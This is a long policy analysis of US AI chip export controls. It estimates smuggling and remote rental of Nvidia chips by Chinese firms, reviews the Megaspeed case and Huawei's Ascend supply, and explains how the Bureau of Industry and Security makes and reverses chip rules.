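Many chips sold to partner countries do end up serving China. Chinese companies have used American chips in those countries on a large scale, and smugglers have probably moved hundreds of thousands more to China itself. A Chinese company can use chips abroad by buying them through a foreign subsidiary or renting them in a foreign data center. The right response depends on whether the chips are smuggled, bought, or rented.

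### What was legal, and when

Sellers have needed a license to send advanced chips to China since October 2022. Nvidia designed weaker models for China and sold them there lawfully, so an Nvidia chip in a Chinese data center isn't necessarily contraband. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimates in *How Much Compute Does China Have?* that these sales included about 1.5 million H20s up to April 2025.

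Foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies could mostly buy chips without a license until November 2023, when BIS extended the license requirement to them worldwide. A gap seems to have opened in practice after BIS stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, although BIS said in guidance a year later that the 2023 requirement had applied all along.

Renting was generally legal until November 19, 2026, except to prohibited customers or for prohibited uses such as military intelligence. BIS could have restricted renting earlier by attaching conditions to chip export licenses, as the Carnegie Endowment pointed out in May 2026, but had not done so.

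### Estimates of diversion

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) estimated that smugglers moved 140,000 chips to China in 2024, with a 90 percent chance that the true number lay between 20,000 and 800,000. As part of this work, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' stock figures implied that about 100,000 H100s were for sale that December, but CNAS considered the data patchy and probably unreliable. Dealers can advertise chips they don't have or chips that another dealer is also advertising.

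*Diversion and resale* (2026), published in April by the research group Epoch AI, gives a later estimate. It converts every chip into H100 equivalents by comparing dense 8-bit operations per second, and it estimates the same flow separately from the export side and the Chinese side. On the export side, it adds up alleged cases from indictments and news reports, discounts them for claims that may be false and chips that may never have arrived, and then scales up for undiscovered cases. On the Chinese side, it multiplies an estimated number of dealers by estimated sales per dealer. The median estimate through the end of 2025 is about 530,000 H100 equivalents from the export side and about 700,000 from the Chinese side. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

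The two medians are fairly close, but each depends on a number that nobody has measured. The export-side median depends on the share of diverted chips that investigators and reporters have found, which Epoch puts between 10 and 80 percent. If 150,000 of the alleged H100 equivalents really reached China, the total would be about 190,000 at a share of 80 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent.

Two cases account for nine-tenths of the roughly 282,000 H100 equivalents in Epoch's list of allegations: 141,000 in a case against employees of the American server maker Supermicro, and 111,000 at Megaspeed. One new case can change an estimate a great deal, as when ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 after news of the Supermicro charges. Its total for both years is 452,000, with a range of about 194,000 to 1.3 million.

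Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China's customs records show $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia's show only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. At the prices in the two large cases, the $3.2 billion gap would buy roughly 180,000 to 210,000 H100 equivalents. But some of those servers may have contained no AI chips, and two countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. For example, if a server goes from Malaysia to China through Hong Kong, Malaysia may record an export to Hong Kong and China an import from Malaysia.

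The flows that researchers can document item by item are tiny by comparison. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found 50 shipments worth about $13.4 million that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. It also found 56 restricted chips in the purchasing records of Chinese universities and research institutes over about six months. These findings show that diversion happens on more than one route, but they are a poor guide to its total size.

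### Estimates for subsidiaries and renting

The evidence on subsidiaries is much weaker. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) cites a Reuters figure of "hundreds of thousands" of chips in about a year, which came from one person in the supply chain. An Nvidia official told Reuters that the company already knew about the license requirement from a Commerce Department letter. If Nvidia followed the letter, most of these chips must have come through other sellers, and the figure looks high.

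ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies rent about 1.03 million H100 equivalents abroad, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. It adds up the foreign clusters that these companies are known or thought to use, then allows for unreported ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor, Malaysia. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) gives a lower bound of 670,000, based on rentals that journalists have reported, and an upper bound of about 9 million. The upper bound is everything the world's cloud companies had for rent after the needs of American frontier developers, so it includes chips that American banks and hospitals were using. King thinks the true figure is probably near the lower bound.

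Adding the subsidiaries' chips to the rented ones could count some chips twice. When a Chinese company's subsidiary installs a chip in Johor, the parent may use it over the internet, and ChinaTalk's figure for renting includes clusters that Chinese companies built abroad themselves.

ChinaTalk's estimates also allow a comparison with the chips China makes and buys legally:

| Source of China's computing power | H100 equivalents | 90 percent range |
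|---|---|---|
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Remote access to chips abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

On these figures, smuggling and remote access together supply about half of China's computing power, and remote access alone supplies more than China's own chip industry. China's total is about an eighth of the world's. A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on how much computing power Chinese companies seem to need, also came to about 2.8 million H100 equivalents, though it involved even more guesswork. The chips inside China equal 1.8 million H100s, or 9 percent of the 20 million sold worldwide, close to the 10 percent that Epoch AI calculated in October 2026. ChinaTalk took many of its figures from Epoch,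 so this agreement is weaker evidence than a match between independent estimates would be.

Chinese companies seem able to use the rented chips for large training runs. ChinaTalk doubts this because of the delay in sending data between China and a distant data center. But in training, the chips mostly exchange data with one another inside the data center, and the delay adds only a fraction of a second to progress reports sent to a developer in Beijing. The Carnegie Endowment found that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on rented Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. If so, Chinese companies' most valuable use of American chips was mostly legal.

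### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, began in 2015 as 7Road International and took its current name in March 2023. Nvidia made it an official cloud partner that November, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, the Nvidia customer blacklisted by US* (2026). By November 2025, Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips.

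The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after finding suspicious activity while monitoring for diversion. In February 2025, Singapore opened its own investigation into possible false declarations in server purchases. In May, Commerce asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed. In June, Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list, and American and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed Alice Huang, then its chief executive. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to its *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026). Megaspeed says Huang left in August 2025.

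Much of the suspicion about Megaspeed comes from a count of its chips. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. The missing chips could be in China, but they could also have been in storage, in transit or at a site that Nvidia didn't visit. Epoch's calculation allows for the possibility that none were diverted.

In early November 2026, news broke that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. China calls the accusation groundless, and Singapore's authorities said they had not investigated her for espionage. The New York Times also reported that Commerce's inquiry had stalled after a lawyer for Nvidia intervened (Stanciuc, *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia’s lawyer stepped in*, 2026). Jensen Huang resigned on November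 12 (Business Standard, *Nvidia's board made a U-turn on Jensen Huang*, 2026). Five days later, Commerce and Justice published their timeline of the investigation, partly to correct what they called inaccurate reporting.

Nvidia's board reinstated him on November 23, saying that input from the American government had left it confident he posed no national security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘I can’t wait to get back to work’*). The same day (November 24 in Singapore), the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six linked companies to the Entity List, according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S’pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026). The six include Swiftdata, which took over Alice Huang's ownership of Megaspeed in late 2023, and Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore.

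License applications to supply the seven companies now face a presumption of denial. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that BIS's rule bases the listing on a "significant risk" of diversion and does not find that any took place. No criminal charges against Megaspeed had been reported by then. Megaspeed says its business is lawful, and Alibaba says that Apex never diverted controlled chips and that it will challenge the listing.

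The case may involve all three ways of serving China. The 50,000 missing chips may have been diverted. C4ADS reports that Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China, and if its ultimate parent had its headquarters there, every purchase since November 2023 would have needed a license. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Apex paid Megaspeed and other companies about $4.2 billion in advance to rent computing capacity in Southeast Asia. Those rentals could have been legal, so a link to Alibaba is weak evidence of smuggling.

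### Charges and outcomes

Under the Trump administration, prosecutors have charged seventeen people in six investigations over the alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. The US Department of Justice cited these numbers in November 2026 as proof of an "extremely strong track record", but the numbers are for charges, not convictions.

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips. The prosecutors allege that $510 million of servers reached China in April and May 2025, and that most of the others went there too, though they give no figure for those. Epoch therefore counts between half and all of the $2.5 billion. It also lists smaller cases involving about 1,600 H100s at ALX Solutions and 400 older A100s at Janford Realtor.

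The strongest evidence from the courts is a plea deal in the case of a company called Hao Global, which indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China. That is less than 0.3 percent of Epoch's estimate for all smuggling. But courts are slow, so a low number of proven cases doesn't mean that little smuggling took place. In the Supermicro case, for example, BIS had put shipments to the buyer on hold long before any charges became public.

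Singapore also charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers worth about $390 million, Fortune (2025) reported. Two entries in Epoch's list total the same amount and represent about 15,600 H100s.

### Would the four approaches have caught these flows?

Quotas would have made the largest cases harder to carry out. Even if Megaspeed's 136,000 chips had been no more powerful than H100s, they would have amounted to 2.7 times a Tier 2 country's three-year quota, although chips bought before 2025 would not have counted. To buy more than the quota allowed, Megaspeed would have needed validated status, which required reporting chip counts every six months. An honest report would have revealed a gap of 50,000 chips, and a false one would have given prosecutors evidence. Most small shipments like those C4ADS found would have qualified for the small-order exception. The AI Diffusion Rule would also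 have done little to limit chip rentals for uses short of frontier training.

Supporters of open sales rely on sellers and inspectors to check buyers. In the Megaspeed case, a count of servers revealed a discrepancy, which partly supports David Sacks's idea that someone can simply go and look at the racks. But the count came after Nvidia had delivered the chips, and it couldn't show where the missing ones were. Nvidia also had a commercial reason to trust a customer that was spending billions.

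Nvidia's own limits on renting were loose. It asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and caps their Chinese business at 49 percent of the services they offer, according to *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026). If Nvidia measures that share in chips, a partner with 100,000 H100s could have rented about 49,000 to Chinese companies, 65 times the amount at which the November 2026 rule requires a license. The cap keeps a partner from working mainly for Chinese customers, but a large partner could still supply them with enough computing power to train an advanced model.

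Negotiated access could have helped most with cooperation between governments. Singapore complained in November 2026 that it had received only "limited" assistance from the United States, despite repeated requests to the FBI and the Justice Department. An agreement on chips could have obliged both sides to share records. Partner governments can also stop diversion themselves. Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country since July 2025, and its customs officers later seized 72 servers worth $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to the OECD's *Malaysia Seizes $13M in Smuggled AI Chips at Kuala Lumpur Airport* (2026). But Malaysia doesn't require data centers to disclose who uses their chips, so it can't give useful assurances about those users.

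Of the four approaches, only licensing by risk deals directly with large-scale renting. If ChinaTalk's estimate is right, Chinese companies were using the equivalent of about 1,350 times the new limit, most of it probably at sites large enough to need a license. Oracle, for example, would need a license to keep serving ByteDance in Johor above the limit, unless the chips only run recommender systems.

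Its effect on smuggling is less certain. Megaspeed's suppliers would now need a license for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand or Indonesia, but a license reviewer in 2023 would have seen an official Nvidia partner that was not under investigation. One of the routes C4ADS found runs through India, which is not one of the five listed countries. The approach also depends on the government's willingness to act on what it knows. Before the Megaspeed listing, Commerce had added nobody to the Entity List since October 2025. Reuters reported in June that Commerce had held off listing more than 100 Chinese companies to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

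None of the approaches needed a new ban to deal with subsidiaries, and BIS could have issued its clarification in May 2025, when it gave up the AI Diffusion Rule, instead of a year later.

### What data would settle the question

Serial numbers would be the most useful data on diversion. Nvidia and the server makers know which chips they shipped, and inspectors could compare those records with the chips that large buyers have installed. For Megaspeed, that would show which 50,000 chips are missing and who received them. Trials in the large cases could also test how many chips reached China. Fully accounting for a few big buyers' chips would still leave out the small dealers, but inspecting randomly chosen smaller buyers would give researchers a measured detection rate to replace Epoch's range of 10 to 80 percent.

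Renting should be easier to measure, since cloud companies bill their customers and know roughly how many chips each customer uses. They don't publish the totals or, as far as King knows, give them to the government. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies what share of their computing power served Chinese companies, and none would say. In January 2024, the Biden administration proposed making cloud companies verify their customers' identities, which would have been a first step toward measuring this.

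The November rule will produce some of this information. By February 17, 2027, data centers that want to keep large Chinese customers must have licenses, and their applications should show how much computing power those customers use. BIS could publish totals by country without naming anyone. It could also look for data centers that should have applied but didn't, by comparing the applications with its monthly reports on American companies' purchases and with electricity use at large sites.

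## Do countries refused American chips turn to Chinese ones?

Nobody has yet documented a country that lost access to American AI chips and replaced them with Chinese ones. In August 2026, Stan reported in *Huawei bid to build Egypt's AI data centres, US counters* that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, had spent more than a year trying to sell its Ascend chips abroad without completing a deal. The argument from market share depends on refused buyers switching to Huawei and staying with it, while the case for quotas depends on those buyers lacking a good alternative for at least a few years.

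To switch to Chinese chips, a buyer needs chips that Huawei is willing to export and that are good enough for the buyer's work. It also needs software that runs on them and funding for a project that American officials may consider illegal. A buyer refused American chips can instead wait for a license, rent computing power from an American cloud company or, as some European governments hope to do, build up local suppliers.

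### How many chips Huawei has to sell

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) summarizes an Epoch AI report that forecast Huawei's output in September 2026. The table gives the report's median estimates.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100 equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100 equivalents, 2028, if Huawei uses only Chinese high-bandwidth memory | about 1 million | nearly 100 million |

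Huawei makes less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, or 6 percent at the top of Epoch AI's range. Its output is limited by a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data. Chinese factories are only beginning to make this memory in quantity. In 2026 they supply enough for about 240,000 of Huawei's Ascend chips. Another 510,000 use foreign memory that Chinese companies stockpiled or smuggled, and the remaining 750,000 use a slower kind. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out by the end of the year.

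Chinese customers want these chips too. TechNode (2026) reported that the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DTs, Huawei's best current model, in Inner Mongolia. That is half the 950DTs Epoch expects Huawei to make in 2026, and the schedule depends on how fast Huawei can produce them. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies also rent more computing power abroad than Huawei produces in a year. A Chinese company would therefore probably have bought any Ascend that goes to Cairo.

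Huawei also keeps many chips for itself. Its data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared it with the largest in the world, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. They measured the cooling equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, then used Huawei's sales to work out which chips were probably inside. They estimated that Horinger holds about 113,000 Ascends, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, or 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2. The estimate is very uncertain, ranging from 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or roughly 3 to 12 percent.

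A shortage on this scale rules out large exports but not small ones. The 300,000 chips that the United States promised Qatar through 2028 are equivalent to at least 680,000 H100s, more than three quarters of everything Huawei makes in 2026. Malaysia's national AI project has a budget of $494 million. Spent entirely on chips at $20,000 each, that would buy fewer than 25,000, under 2 percent of Huawei's output. Huawei can't replace Nvidia in the Gulf, but it could supply a few small government projects if it or Beijing put them ahead of customers at home.

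American sales to China could make that decision easier. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, calculated that three million Nvidia H200s would give China more computing power than its own industry could produce until 2028 or 2029, and could help it build competing data centers around the world. A Chinese cloud company with enough H200s needs fewer Ascends, which Huawei could then export to countries such as Malaysia.

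### Performance and price

The Ascend 950DT performs about 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of 8,000, roughly half that of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The B300, a current Nvidia chip, is almost seven times as fast as the 950DT in 4-bit arithmetic.

A lower price makes up for part of this. The 950DT has no official price, so Epoch assumes $20,000, against roughly $40,000 for a B300. At those prices, a dollar spent on Nvidia buys 3.4 times as much arithmetic as one spent on Huawei, and Huawei would have to cut its price to about $5,900 to match it. But a dollar buys the same memory bandwidth from either company. Bandwidth often limits a chip when a model generates an answer, because the chip has to keep rereading the model's weights as the text grows. So a ministry that wants to run a chatbot for its civil servants gives up less by choosing Huawei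 than a company that wants to train a frontier model. It would still pay more for electricity, since Ascends are less efficient.

Huawei also tries to compensate by connecting more chips. One of its current systems links 384, and it plans to ship another this year that links up to 8,192, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72. Huawei probably competes best in this area. However, the largest systems need careful programming because messages between distant chips pass through shared connections that are sometimes congested. Huawei hasn't published the measurements that would show how well these systems work.

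### Which models run on Huawei chips

Huawei's programming platform, CANN, is years behind Nvidia's CUDA. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips.

Running a finished model is easier, and Huawei has made real progress on it. When DeepSeek released V4 in 2026, Huawei announced that all its large Ascend systems were ready to run it, according to the South China Morning Post. DeepSeek at first expected V4 to have throughput problems until the second half of the year, around when the Ascend 950 was due. In December 2026, DeepSeek reported that Ascend 950s were handling substantial live traffic for a newer model, V4.1 Flash, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips*. Substantial could mean a tenth of the traffic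 or most of it, but either would show that the chips work in a commercial service.

Training on Chinese chips is also becoming more common. Tom's Hardware reported that the developer Z.ai had finished a 1-gigawatt data center containing only Chinese chips, probably Huawei's, and had switched on part of it to train its GLM models. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, reports training a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether that claim is plausible. But DeepSeek has no plans to train on its 160,000 new Ascend chips, and Chinese developers still choose Nvidia when they can get it.

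How hard the software problem is for a foreign buyer depends on the software it already uses. A bank with years of CUDA code would find it hard to switch, but a government with no existing AI software could install DeepSeek on Huawei's Ascend chips and use code that DeepSeek has already tested with its own customers.

### Chinese models without Chinese chips

China's AI chips and its open-weight models, which anyone can download, spread separately, though reports of China's growing influence in AI often combine them. DeepSeek V4 runs on Nvidia chips as well as Huawei's, and the research firm SemiAnalysis fixed a piece of Nvidia's software so that V4 would run properly. A company in Jakarta can use a Chinese model on Nvidia H100s without buying anything from Huawei.

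The popularity of Chinese models is therefore poor evidence that Chinese chips are replacing American ones. Chip policy can also do little to change that popularity. The company in Jakarta could have downloaded DeepSeek even under a quota, and selling it unlimited H100s would not make it choose an American model.

Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* raises the possibility that Chinese chips and efficient open models together could move the center of AI development from the United States to China. If developers tune their most popular models for Huawei's Ascend chips and publish the code, foreign operators will find the chips easier to adopt, provided they can buy them.

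### The American warning about Ascend chips

BIS based its May 13, 2025, warning about Chinese AI chips on General Prohibition 10, which bars anyone from dealing in goods they know are connected with an export violation. Dealing includes buying, using, financing and servicing the goods.

According to BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), Huawei probably designed its Ascend chips with American software, or a foundry made them on equipment derived from American technology, so the chips are subject to American export law even if they never leave China. Huawei probably needed a license to send its designs to the foundry, and the foundry needed another to send back the finished chips. If nobody had those licenses, the transfers broke the law, and a Malaysian company that knowingly uses the chips may be breaking it too.

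The Commerce Department's first announcement was blunter than the guidance and referred to use "anywhere in the world" (Bloomberg Law, *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules*, 2025). The department then removed those words during a dispute with Beijing (The Star, *Malaysian govt not involved in Skyvast-Huawei AI initiatives, Miti clarifies*, 2025). Crowell & Moring still read the guidance as an effective ban for companies of any nationality (*U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule*). In principle, a buyer could avoid the ban by confirming that BIS had licensed every step of production, but Huawei seems unlikely to provide the proof.

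BIS named three chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and made clear that the list was not complete. The guidance covers any chip that exceeds the control thresholds and comes from a company based in an arms-embargoed country. The Ascend 950DT has a TPP of 8,000, well above the threshold of 4,800, so the guidance covers it too.

The threat is serious for a cloud company that also runs Nvidia servers, because BIS can cut off its American supplies. The threat also makes financing harder, because a bank with business in New York has little reason to risk a penalty for one data center in Kuala Lumpur. The money would probably have to come from the buyer's own budget or from China. A foreign government would be harder to punish without a diplomatic quarrel, and governments have been Huawei's most promising customers.

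All this makes Huawei's lack of exports harder to interpret. Buyers may have stayed away because the chips were scarce or slow, or because their lawyers advised against them. If legal advice was the main reason, the United States can restrict Nvidia's sales more freely than supporters of open sales believe, as long as foreign companies take the warning seriously.

### Malaysia, the Gulf and Egypt

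Six days after the warning, Malaysia's deputy communications minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that her country would be the first to use Ascend servers "at national scale". It planned to install 3,000 units by 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Malaysia Downplays Huawei Deal as US Checks China's AI Reach* (2025). The government distanced itself from the plan a day later. The project belonged to a private company, Skyvast, whose first system contained eight Ascends and hosted a DeepSeek model, according to Developing Telecoms' *Malaysia ministry backtracks on use of Huawei GPUs in sovereign AI stack*. Kamil (2025), in *Full-Stack AI Infrastructure Not A Government Initiative, Says MITI*, reported that there had been no sales of Ascends in Malaysia, which is hard to reconcile with Skyvast's eight unless they were on loan.

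David Sacks took the announcement as proof that "the full Chinese stack is here" and, as Fortune (2025) reported, cited it to justify repealing the AI Diffusion Rule. It was weak evidence for repeal, because Skyvast had not been refused American chips when it turned to Huawei. BIS had never enforced the rule, so Malaysian companies could still buy H100s without a license. Even under the rule, Malaysia could have imported nearly 50,000 H100s, far more computing power than 3,000 eight-chip Huawei servers would have provided.

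Huawei also approached buyers in the Gulf and elsewhere in Southeast Asia in 2025. It had only a couple of thousand chips to offer, and they were its second-best model because it could not make enough of the best one. The closest thing to a test is the Gulf, where G42 waited six months for its first American license and did not switch to Chinese chips. But Washington had promised the UAE hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, which made waiting worthwhile, and a country without such a promise might not wait as long.

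In 2026 Huawei had better chips to sell. In June the head of its cloud business in Latin America said it was considering deploying its Ascend AI chips there (Patrick, 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). In August it bid to build data centers for the Egyptian government within 12 months, with 1,408 Ascend 950s for training and 600 other chips for running models. Stan estimates that the whole order was equivalent to a few hundred top Nvidia chips. The State Department still thought it worth assembling a rival bid from Nvidia, AMD and Microsoft.

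Lee (2026) reports in *Xi Came to Cairo. The Big Tech Deal Went to Washington* that Egypt announced a $1 billion, 200-megawatt data center built with Nvidia technology soon after President Xi Jinping visited Cairo in September. Huawei may still win the smaller government project, since Egypt could easily want both.

The same month, Malaysia was again considering Huawei chips, this time Ascend 910Cs for a data project run by the state-linked company Telekom Malaysia. The choice would make it the first foreign government known to have chosen Chinese AI chips over American ones, according to Telecompaper's *Malaysia considers using Huawei chips for USD 494 million national AI project*. By December, after pressure from the Trump administration, Malaysia was preparing two separate systems, one with American technology and one with Chinese, according to The Star's *Malaysia said to grant US request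 on AI project to counter China* (2026).

Malaysia was not reacting to a refusal this time either, since reports that it was leaning toward Huawei came two months before the American license requirement in November. The aim was greater control over national data, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Malaysia Eyes Huawei Chips for AI Project Despite US Warning* (2026). Open sales would not necessarily satisfy a government with that aim, because it would still depend on the United States however many Nvidia chips it could buy.

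Egypt and Malaysia each got a counteroffer from the United States by talking to Huawei. Other governments will have noticed, and some may now negotiate with Huawei mainly to get better terms from the United States, so deliveries are much better evidence that a country has switched to Chinese chips than announcements are.

### From 2026 to 2028

Huawei's shortage in 2026 may not last. On Epoch's figures, if Huawei depended on Chinese high-bandwidth memory, it would make about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2028, hardly more than its total for 2026. The true figure could well be higher, because this leaves out smuggled memory and slower types of memory. In 2026, more than four fifths of Huawei's chips use one of these or memory from the old stockpile. But to reach even 11 percent of Nvidia's output, Huawei would have to smuggle ten times as much memory as Chinese factories supplied to it, which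 Epoch considers implausible.

Epoch calculates that Huawei might make 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory factories. Nvidia would still be far ahead, but Huawei could supply small countries without matching it. If Huawei makes a million H100 equivalents in 2028, 5 percent of them would be 50,000, as many as the AI Diffusion Rule allowed a Tier 2 country over three years. Five percent of the projected 2030 output would cover that allowance for at least a dozen countries.

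Whether Huawei exports that 5 percent depends on Chinese demand, which is also growing. The Council on Foreign Relations expects China's shortage to worsen. It also claims that Huawei would still produce less than half of Nvidia's output even if it increased production a hundredfold by 2027. That is too pessimistic by Epoch's main estimate, in which Nvidia makes only about 26 times as much computing power as Huawei in 2026. But the shortage can still worsen while production rises if Chinese developers' needs grow faster.

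Huawei's chips will also improve. The company plans to sell the Ascend 960 in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Epoch expects the first Ascend chip about as powerful as Nvidia's B200 to arrive in late 2028, four years after the B200. That would be too late for anyone competing at the frontier, but an equivalent chip would probably still suit a hospital that is happy with B200s today. Huawei already brought parts of its plan forward in September 2026.

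The AI Diffusion Rule set quotas only through 2027, and Huawei could not have filled much of the gap before they ended. A quota that lasted until 2030 would be much more likely to send buyers to Huawei, and officials who extended one would need new evidence about Chinese supply.

### What would settle the question

The National's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to South-East Asia amid US crackdown* (2026) reported that Nvidia stopped shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia in November 2026. The halt lets researchers test whether buyers refused American chips turn to Chinese ones. They could record whether each company whose orders stopped waited, rented from an American cloud company, bought Huawei's Ascend chips or gave up. They should compare these companies with similar ones in countries such as the Philippines, where the new license requirement does not apply. If Huawei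 wins customers equally fast in both groups of countries, American refusals are not the cause.

The comparison needs a count of Ascend chips running outside China, by country and model. Satellite images won't reveal a few thousand chips in an ordinary building, so the count would have to come from customs records, purchase contracts and inspections. Malaysia's Chinese system is the obvious place to start. Its contract should show how many chips Huawei supplied, at what price, and who financed them. Its delivery dates would show whether Huawei fills DeepSeek's orders before a foreign government's.

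## How American chip rules are made and reversed

The United States moved among four approaches to partner countries in less than two years without Congress having to pass a law. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the executive branch decide which items to control, which buyers need a license and who gets one. The act leaves performance thresholds for chips, quotas and lists of countries entitled to buy to BIS, which can change them as easily as it set them.

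### What the law does not require

Most federal agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act when they write regulations. An agency normally publishes a proposal, takes public comments, answers the important ones, and waits at least 30 days before the final rule takes effect. Anyone the rule harms can ask a court to strike it down as arbitrary. To repeal the rule, the agency has to repeat these steps and give good reasons, so companies usually see a reversal coming.

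The Export Control Reform Act exempts export controls from almost all the usual requirements for federal rulemaking, including the usual court review. The main exception is that the government must take comments when it identifies new "emerging" technologies to control. The president must notify one Senate committee and one House committee before amending the regulations and explain the reason for the change, but the committees can't block it.

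Congress had made a similar choice in its 1979 export control law, which was the only major one that exempted the Commerce Department from the usual court review, according to the National Academies. In that law, Congress also declared that it intended the public to take part in rulemaking where practicable (U.S. Code, *Administrative procedure and judicial review*, 2000). The corresponding section of the 2018 act has no such declaration.

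A company can still sue BIS for going beyond the statute or violating the Constitution, but it can't make the usual argument that the agency reasoned badly or ignored evidence. A chip company also has a practical reason not to sue, since it will need more licenses from BIS.

### The tools BIS uses

BIS has issued most of its major chip controls as interim final rules, including those of October 2022 and October 2023, the AI Diffusion Rule and the rule of November 2026. Companies can comment only after BIS has made its decision. For the Diffusion Rule, comments were due on May 15, 2025, the day most of the compliance duties began, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. BIS also doesn't have to consider the comments before it changes the rules again.

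BIS can act faster still by writing to a single company to say that it now needs a license for a particular product or customer. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, explains that these "is-informed" letters take effect immediately and that the government has used them to block chip sales to China. The letters are private, though they often come before a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. A buyer in Malaysia may therefore not learn of a letter until its order fails to arrive.

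A license gives a buyer limited protection because the regulations let BIS revise, suspend or revoke any license or license exception without notice. Revocation doesn't bring back chips that a data center has already installed, but it can stop deliveries still to come. Officials can also apply the same written standard more or less generously, and a buyer can't tell from the regulations how they will apply it. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, for example, that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed his staff to approve H200 sales faster.

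BIS also issues guidance on how it interprets its rules, and companies rely on that guidance when they invest. In 2009, it issued an opinion that renting out computing power is not an export. Cloud companies built a large international business on that interpretation for almost 18 years before the November 2026 rule narrowed it.

### The afterlife of the AI Diffusion Rule

On May 13, 2025, BIS announced in a press release that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule and had told its enforcement officials not to enforce it. But a press release can't amend a regulation, so the license requirement, the tiers and the quotas stayed in the text for another 18 months, and a seller still formally needed a license or an exception to ship H100s to Toronto.

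The law firm Baker McKenzie concluded that, for practical purposes, the announcement appeared to restore the earlier regulations. It was sensible to treat the Toronto sale that way, but the announcement did not guarantee that the seller would avoid a penalty. The government generally has five years to seek one, and a later administration could have taken a different view. The seller would then have had a strong defense, because it had relied on BIS's own statement.

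The rules on sales to the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies were much less clear. Since November 17, 2023, section 744.23 of the regulations had required a license to sell advanced chips to these subsidiaries. The Diffusion Rule required a license worldwide, so BIS merged the older requirement for the more powerful chips into the new one, in section 742.6. Four months later, BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which now contained that older requirement.

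In the summer of 2025, lawyers could have disagreed about whether a dealer needed a license to sell H100s to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. One could say that the dealer still needed a license because BIS had dropped only what the Diffusion Rule added. Another could point out that the requirement in section 744.23 no longer covered H100s, and that the sale now fell under the worldwide requirement in section 742.6, which BIS had stopped enforcing.

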